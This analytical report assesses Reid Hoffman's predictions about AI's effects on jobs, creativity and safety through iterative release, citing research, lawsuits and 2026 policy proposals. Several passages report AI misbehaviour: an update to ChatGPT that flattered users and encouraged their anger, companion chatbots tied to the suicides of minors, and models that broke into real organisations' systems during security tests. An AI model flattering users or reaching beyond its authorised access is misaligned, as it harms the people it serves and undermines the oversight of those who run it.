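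Hoffman's forecasts for particular professions are better. He expects the sales profession to shrink while the remaining salespeople become more productive and are probably paid more (p. 125). The first jobs to go would be junior cold-calling jobs, which often lead to full sales positions (pp. 124–125). In law, he thinks AI could take over reading thousands of near-identical contracts and make "an often-unhappy profession" happier (p. 127). Neither forecast has a date, so neither can be tested yet. The sales forecast at least has measurable signs, falling employment and rising pay per head, and he would be half right if only employment fell.

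The sales forecast also shows that the idea of amplification leaves out the workers AI displaces. AI amplifies the salesperson who stays and displaces the one who leaves, so an average across the two could show a gain despite the lost job. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found for Gallup that American employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, but that they were already more likely to have good jobs.

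Hoffman also sees a problem in consulting. If AI does the research and the slides, clients will stop paying for young analysts to "turn the crank", so he asks how the next generation of partners will learn the trade (p. 129). He tentatively suggests training them in AI simulations (p. 130). This is a good question, but it gets no verdict because it is more a question than a forecast. The accounting firm PwC has since found that employers ask for more senior skills in entry-level roles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*). Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, now warns companies that cutting entry-level jobs could leave them without their future workforce (Fore, *MIT AI expert warns automating Gen Z entry-level jobs could backfire*).

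### Is AI to blame for the shortage of first jobs?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more pessimistic. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Hoffman phoned him about the forecast. In the Masters of Scale interview that June, Hoffman agreed that people were underestimating AI's effect on jobs but expected the change to take "a decade or three", with many years of "person plus AI" first. He still thought customer service jobs were among the most at risk, because their scripts already make people act like robots.

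Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, so it cannot be tested yet either. Job losses so far are much smaller than those he warned of. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs estimated net US job losses from AI at about 16,000 a month in April 2026 and about 11,000 in June. The June rate would come to about 130,000 a year, out of around 160 million jobs. Young people bear a disproportionate share of these losses. Graduate unemployment rose from 3.6% in 2019 to 5.6% in 2026, and by the middle of that year 35% of "entry-level" job adverts asked for at least three years' experience.

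Hoffman says that most of this has other causes. On the podcast that Lichtenberg reported on, he said companies had hired too many people in the pandemic, found remote work harder than they expected, and could not plan in such a turbulent world. He says blaming AI gives them a better story, and he calls this "AI washing". Graduate unemployment alone can't show whether he is right, because AI spread in the same few years that companies faced these other problems.

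The best evidence against Hoffman comes from a comparison inside firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to young workers in other occupations at the same firms, while older workers in the exposed occupations did better. A firm that cannot plan, or that hired too many people of every kind, would not produce this pattern. The result also held when the researchers excluded either technology firms or jobs that people can do from home, which addresses two of Hoffman's explanations. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, now track entry-level jobs on a live dashboard.

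The weak point is the word "exposed", which researchers usually judge from what AI could do in a job or from logs of what people ask chatbots. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain only 5% to 53% of the differences in actual use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical jobs, for example, score high on exposure, but clerical workers use relatively little AI. Bick and colleagues also criticise measures built on chat logs, which Brynjolfsson has used, because the logs rarely reveal the user's occupation. The payroll records show that something is hurting young people in certain jobs, and AI is the most likely single cause. But nobody has yet shown how much of the harm it caused. Hoffman's "most" could be right for graduates as a whole but is harder to defend for young programmers.

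Hoffman advises graduates to become "generation AI" and sell employers their skill with the tools. This is sensible advice for any one graduate, but if they all follow it, none stands out, and the number of openings stays the same. American workers in general have become more worried about their jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% think technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

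### Better stories that are more alike

Hoffman opens his chapter on creativity with a conversation in which he frightens a Grammy-winning musician by telling him that software can produce songs in the style of John Lennon. Hoffman then suggests that Lennon could have used it to try several versions of an idea and keep the best ten seconds of each (pp. 46–47), and the musician asks when he can have the software. Hoffman concludes from this conversation and a friend's experiments with a film script that AI will become an essential tool "for creative work of all kinds" (p. 51), and that it will aid creative people instead of replacing them (p. 56). He has since made an AI-generated Christmas album, which he discussed on Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*.

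Both examples are of people who were already successful. The friend, a television writer, found GPT-4's dialogue "terrible" but used it as a "truffle pig" to find a plot twist about a donated kidney (pp. 51–54). He knew which ideas to throw away and had a network interested in his work. Hoffman asks whether "the good stuff" won't still be good when AI floods the market (p. 50). It will, but an illustrator who lives on routine commissions can lose them to cheap images that are good enough, and those commissions may pay for the good stuff. Hoffman partly admits this on page 61, saying that "festivals and ribbons" won't put food on anyone's table.

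Doshi and Hauser ran the most relevant experiment, published as *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, but those stories were more alike. Ratings improved most for the least creative writers and little for the most creative.

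This result supports Hoffman on the individual writer but counts against him on the "true artists" he expected to benefit (p. 50). If AI lifts weak writers towards the level of strong ones, the strong ones lose some of their lead. The sameness is also hard for any one writer to notice. The kidney twist seemed fresh to Hoffman's friend because he saw only his own conversation, but a thousand other writers could have been getting similar ideas. The stories were only a few sentences long, though, and the writers were not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show how AI would affect a novelist over a year.

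Hoffman also asks who owns the results and what AI companies owe the artists whose work they train on (pp. 61–62). He thinks it reasonable for artists to fear posting their work online, and he likes Glaze, a tool that alters an image so that AI cannot learn its style. Courts have since given partial answers. An American appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, which fits Hoffman's picture of an artist directing a tool. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors and publishers. The payment was for the piracy, and under the ruling authors have no claim against a company that buys one copy of each book.

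Licensing may do more for some artists. Universal Music, for example, settled with the AI music service Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license recordings to it. But rights owners make these deals, and a musician's share of the money depends on their existing contract.

Hoffman's forecast that AI would become an essential creative tool can't be tested yet, because "creative work of all kinds" is too broad and he gives no date. The evidence for it is strongest in commercial work, where four in five public relations specialists use AI and 55% of people who design websites use it to design them. High usage doesn't show whether good artists earn more. An illustrator, for example, may start using AI because clients now pay half as much.

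### When AI leads the work

Hoffman's forecasts treat AI as a copilot that needs a person in charge. On page 12 of *Impromptu*, he explains that LLMs don't, "or at least haven't yet", learn principles that let them use common sense or "make new inferences about how the world works". Because he says "yet", he wouldn't be simply wrong if LLMs gained these abilities, but the book's account of jobs and art relies on people having the important ideas.

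Hoffman was more excited about AI than almost anyone in 2023, but he still underestimated it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The researchers checked, simplified and explained the result.

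Programming has changed in the same way. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and that engineers approve it. Agents at the payments company Stripe complete more than 1,300 code changes a week that contain no human-written code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). These figures measure the volume of code, and more code does not always make better software.

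Hoffman's answer in *Impromptu* is that readers should think of themselves as "a director, not a carpenter" (p. 133). By 2025 he was telling Masters of Scale that every knowledge worker would manage a team of AI agents "within a small number of years". On this view, AI still amplifies people's work as long as a person chooses the goal and judges the result. The three computer scientists needed years of training to judge the result.

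But a company may need fewer people to direct AI than it needed to do the work. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, requires its teams to show why AI can't do a job before they ask to hire someone (*Vibe Coding*). Approving work also gives people less control than doing it, because a reviewer with a hundred changes to check in a morning will approve some without checking them properly. People learn to judge code largely by writing it. If agents write the simple code that juniors used to learn on, software companies will face the question Hoffman asked about consultants, and an AI simulation would have to teach people to catch mistakes that the AI itself does not detect.

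## Has releasing AI early and correcting it in use kept it safe?

Hoffman relies on the public to find the mistakes AI developers miss. This has worked for faults that users notice at once and developers can fix on their own servers. It worked badly for teenagers who confided in companion chatbots, because the main protections came only after some of them had died. In December 2026, two leading laboratories decided that one set of discoveries was too sensitive to release at all.

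### The argument of "Superagency"

While promoting *Superagency* in January 2025, Hoffman sorted opinion about AI into four camps. According to Knowledge at Wharton, doomers think AI threatens human survival and want to stop it, gloomers expect it to take people's jobs whatever anyone does, and zoomers want to develop it at full speed. Hoffman's own camp, the bloomers, want to move forward while "tapping the brakes".

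The camps combine two separate questions, how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Amodei expects great benefits, takes the risk of extinction seriously and wants regulation, so he doesn't fit neatly into any of them. *Doomers, Bloomers, and Zoomers* (Grindlinger, 2025) reports that Hillary Clinton, at an event with Hoffman, placed herself between bloomer and gloomer because she liked the optimism but worried about people who "don't see the curb and drive off over the cliff".

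Hoffman and Beato's case against a ban on AI rests on competition between companies and countries. In the introduction that Griscom reprinted, they add that the more powerful a technology is, the harder it is to get everyone to give it up. They go too far when they claim that humans will create any technology they can, since nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists, three decades after Dolly the sheep. But cloning a person brings a country no power, while AI might bring a great deal, so a ban on AI would be much harder to keep than one on human cloning.

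In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato (2025) argue that no regulator can predict what millions of people will do with a chatbot, so AI should be deployed iteratively. They call one chapter "Innovation is Safety". Shortform's *Superagency*, a summary of the book, explains the idea with early versions of ChatGPT, whose false statements and inappropriate replies came to light through large-scale use. A favourable review from November 2025, also titled *Superagency*, quotes the bloomers' belief that giving AI to a wide range of users is the "fastest and most effective way" to make it safer. This is the main claim to test against the evidence.

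Developers also need data to learn from use, and the book defends sharing it. Hoffman and Beato use the term "private commons" for services that companies own but that work as quasi-public infrastructure. People give up some privacy for something useful, and the *Superagency* review says the book treats GPS as a model for this. GPS is an odd choice, because a GPS receiver sends no data about its user to the satellites, and the American government pays for them. GPS shows that shared infrastructure can help everyone, but not that people gain by handing their data to a company.

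A private owner can also go bankrupt. When the companion service Character.AI did so in October 2026, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

### What regulation does Hoffman accept?

In *Impromptu*, Hoffman accepts "the necessity of regulation" (p. 211) but proposes hardly any. He opposes pre-emptive bans (p. 207), thinks it is too early to know which rules AI needs (p. 161), and quotes Altman's support for independent audits before release (p. 217).

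By January 2025 he had a more definite list, given in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025). He said governments should first guard against the worst misuse, by terrorists, rogue states and criminals who might take down the power grid. Companies should have safety plans and be able to explain what they have tested. Auditors should check them, and government should be able to see the results. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which had pressed developers to do much of this. That March he said in Amanpour and Company's *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future* (2025) that early rules should leave out lesser problems such as hallucinations, which developers can fix as they go.

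Hoffman would rather set a target and fine companies that miss it than tell them how to meet it. For terrorist videos on social media, for example, a company would pay little or nothing if one person saw a video, a fee once 10,000 people had seen it, and a larger fee at 100,000. This gives the company's engineers a reason to solve the problem. The approach suits harms that spread gradually and can be counted, but not a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager, where even one case is unacceptable, or a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

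The Kirkus review of *Superagency* accuses the book of promoting "industry-friendly ideas" through false dichotomies and poor comparisons. Hoffman and Beato write, for instance, that laws against robbery reduce muggings without ending them, and that AI rules can't remove all risk either. The comparison leaves out what critics most want, inspection of a system before it does damage, because robbery laws mostly punish people afterwards. Hoffman could fairly reply that he supports audits. But the charge of false dichotomy fits his remark, which Grindlinger reported, that holding a large system to "zero error is an attempt to stop the future". Regulators can require checks in advance without demanding zero error, as aviation regulators do when they certify an aircraft before it carries passengers.

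Hoffman's favourite precedent, the car, is less comforting than he suggests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that carmakers resisted seat belts and that society made them give way. But American law did not require belts in new cars until 1968, by which time well over a million Americans had died on the roads. Drivers had learned from use long before then that crashes killed people, but manufacturers had no reason to act on it.

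### When early release works

Suppose a fault harms *h* people a day, nobody notices it for *D* days, and the developer then takes *F* days to fix it. The number of people harmed is:

*h(D + F)*

Releasing early and correcting later works well when all three numbers are small and people can recover from the harm. It also requires someone who can make the correction and has a reason to. Hoffman and Beato assume that most of these conditions are met.

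The Bing chatbot, Hoffman's example on page 162, meets every condition. In February 2023 it insulted users and declared its love for a reporter. Users published the conversations within days, so *D* was short. Most of those affected were only unsettled. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's servers, and the bad publicity gave Microsoft a strong reason to act, so it capped the length of conversations about ten days after launch. Hoffman concludes that a company can recall software with "great speed and completeness". That is true of *F*, but a fast recall doesn't help people notice the fault or undo harm already done.

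OpenAI had a similar success in April 2025. An update made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that its tests had looked good and that some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off before the release. As Hoffman would expect, OpenAI found the problem through public use after its tests had missed it. But because some testers had already noticed something wrong, a more cautious company could have learned the same lesson without releasing the update.

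Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, so *F* has no end. Hoffman recognizes this. He spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that open weights call for caution because criminals can retrain a model to help with biological weapons. The same week, he told Goldman that open models are good for research and that there was not yet any data on how easily criminals could misuse them.

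In October 2026, attackers overheated supermarket refrigerators across France. Hoffman thinks they probably used open-weight models without safety limits, though he admitted he had no inside information (Lichtenberg, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, 2026). France blames a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

### Companion chatbots and the deaths of minors

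In *Impromptu*, Hoffman lists tragedies that people foresee from AI, including a depressed person who consults an LLM and then dies by suicide (p. 210). He also writes that he is not saying society should wait for "enough" tragedies before it drafts safety rules (p. 161). Society more or less did wait for tragedies before drafting safety rules for companion chatbots.

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued that October, and the company announced new protections for minors around the same time. It did not bar under-18s from open-ended conversations until November 2025, 21 months after his death. Other families also sued. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reports the company's bankruptcy and notes the lawsuits over minors' deaths.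 Character.AI agreed to settle the Florida case, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, and suicide usually has several causes.

The case still fails most of the conditions. The conversations were private, so outsiders couldn't see the problem, and parents were often the last to learn of it. The harm was irreversible. The owner of a companion app also benefits when users spend more time on it, and so has a reason to delay the most effective fix.

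Hoffman's own company, Inflection, saw the danger without waiting for a death. In Liedtke (2025), *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, he explained that if a user called Inflection's chatbot Pi their best friend, Pi would say it was only an AI companion and ask about their human friends. This weakens a defence Hoffman could offer, that someone had to learn these lessons and that companies and lawmakers have now learned them. California, for example, passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. But the rest of the industry had lacked a rule, or a strong enough incentive, to make it do what Inflection did.

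Social media is a further warning that user feedback may not prevent harm. Companies had well over a decade of feedback from billions of users, yet Hoffman now counts social media among the technologies that have done real harm. In *AI for All Americans* (2026), he tells doubters to "ask any parent" about its effects on children's mental health.

The evidence partly supports the claim that wide access is the fastest way to make AI safer. The claim holds for visible, reversible faults in software that a company controls. For harm that vulnerable people suffered in private, wide access exposed the problem slowly and did not by itself lead to a remedy.

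### Mistakes that nobody can take back

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, defines the two sides of this dispute in *Permissionless Innovation*. Permissionless innovation lets people try new technologies by default, while the precautionary principle requires developers to prove first that theirs will do no harm. Few people in the AI debate hold the precautionary position in this strict form, since nobody can prove that anything is harmless.

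Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and emerging technology at Arizona State University, criticises Hoffman's side in Future of Being Human's *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, asking what could go wrong "as we prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI. The Digital Speaker's *AI Without a Safety Net*, a comment on Maynard's essay, argues that later fixes don't help when a mistake is irreversible, and gives biased automated decisions as an example. A company can quickly correct a biased lending model, but that doesn't return the house a family lost because of it. The objection is much stronger for a pandemic or an AI that escapes human control, because there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

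Hoffman's best reply is that delay can also do irreversible harm. People die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the suffering before a good medical assistant arrives is "all on us". Strict rules may also push development to countries with less oversight, which *Radical Optionality* concedes even though it takes irreversible harm seriously. Which side is right depends on how likely the worst outcomes are, because even a small chance of losing everything can outweigh years of medical progress, unless that chance is negligible.

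Some accidents now happen while a developer is still testing a model, so releasing products gradually can't prevent them. In 2026, models from several leading companies entered real organisations' systems during security tests. CNN reported one case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

The clearest departure from learning by release came on December 5, 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They found the weaknesses before any attacker was known to have used them, which is as early as anyone could hope for. Fixing them is harder, because organisations have to replace cryptography in millions of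 systems, including some chips. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers exploit the weaknesses before they were fixed.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argues that a dangerous ability usually appears in the most advanced models first and spreads later, and that society should use the time in between to prepare its defences. Like Hoffman, she distrusts plans to restrict access to AI. But in *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025), she warns that AI beyond human control, or in very few hands, could end the open experimentation that Hoffman values. He would answer that wide access spreads power. It lets more people use AI, but a handful of companies still decide what to build and what to withhold.

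### From other people's fear to "genuine existential risk"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hoffman opposed a pause, and he still did in 2025, when he and Beato listed "pauses" among the efforts to stop history that they said would not help people meet AI's challenges. In their introduction, as Griscom reprinted it, they describe extinction as something that "some" developers believe in, then ask whether such stories are the right ones. They also argue that AI could reduce other great dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics.

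That January, Hoffman told Liedtke that he compares risks with driving to the airport. If a risk is about that size, he doesn't worry much, but if it could be existential, he said people should put more energy into steering. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a 20-mile drive carries roughly a 1 in 4 million chance of a death. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Nobody has data on extinction, so the researchers may be badly wrong, but their estimate would have to be about 200,000 times too high for the risk to match that of the drive.

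Hoffman was also unclear about what he was comparing. He told Liedtke that "some version of superintelligence" already existed. Three days after that interview appeared, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was "not at all clear" people would ever build a superintelligence. He probably meant AI that beats people at some tasks in the first statement and at nearly all tasks in the second.

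Hoffman's language changed on September 16, 2026, when he wrote in *AI for All Americans* that "there is genuine existential risk" and that it is "genuinely complicated". Amodei had just called for slower progress on the most powerful models and for independent evaluators inside laboratories, and Altman had agreed. Hoffman called Amodei's proposal serious and applauded both men, but complained that a deal on pace does not address how ordinary people will benefit.

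He therefore proposed a "dual mandate" for America, to bring prosperity to the many and to keep the country's lead in AI. Safety is a condition on both goals. His example is data centres, where he wants local governments to bargain in public for benefits before they approve anything. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026) reports that he suggested free AI assistants for health, education and legal problems in an interview with the Washington Post that month. He also urged caution about slowing down, saying that although AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, it could also speed up vaccines and strengthen defences.

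The dual mandate is a proposal, so this report gives no verdict on it, but it fits poorly with the argument of *Superagency*. In 2025, Hoffman compared coordination to herding armed cats. He now writes that companies and governments can negotiate when AI is "safe enough to advance". If they can, coordination is less hopeless than his comparison suggested. He still rejects a full moratorium because he expects hostile countries to ignore it.

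On December 7, at a Fortune conference that Lichtenberg reported on, Hoffman forecast that 2027 would be "a cyber hurricane" and said there was an above-zero chance that people would need to rewrite the internet. The hurricane forecast is not yet testable. It gives a date but no measure of damage, and Hoffman said the hurricane had already started. He proposed putting more computing power into defence. He again argued against slowing down, saying that doing so doesn't give people "better predictive abilities".

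Hoffman now says he himself sees a risk of extinction from AI, and he has praised a plan to slow the most powerful models. But his belief that more AI is the answer has hardly changed since 2023.

### Time to correct mistakes

The main reason to slow down is that iterative deployment needs time between versions, not that slowing down would improve prediction. If a new model arrives every *T* days, and *T* is shorter than the time needed to find and fix faults (*D + F*), the next model is in use before anyone has fixed the last one. A slower pace makes *T* longer, so a bloomer who relies on iterative deployment also has a reason to want it.

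Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would do this directly, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Ninety days would have been ample time to correct Bing's insults or ChatGPT's flattery, but far too little to correct the problems at Character.AI. It is probably also too little to replace cryptography.

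Three proposals in Congress differ in how far they would let developers release AI models first and correct them in use. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it comes closest to Hoffman's preference for measuring first. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is the opposite of permissionless innovation.

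The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, an idea Hoffman has praised, and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties without being told to. Liability would give companies a reason to act, which Character.AI long lacked. The act would also let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. Hoffman wrote in September that decisions made in the next 36 months would be crucial, but most of the act's measures would take half that time, 18 months, to start.
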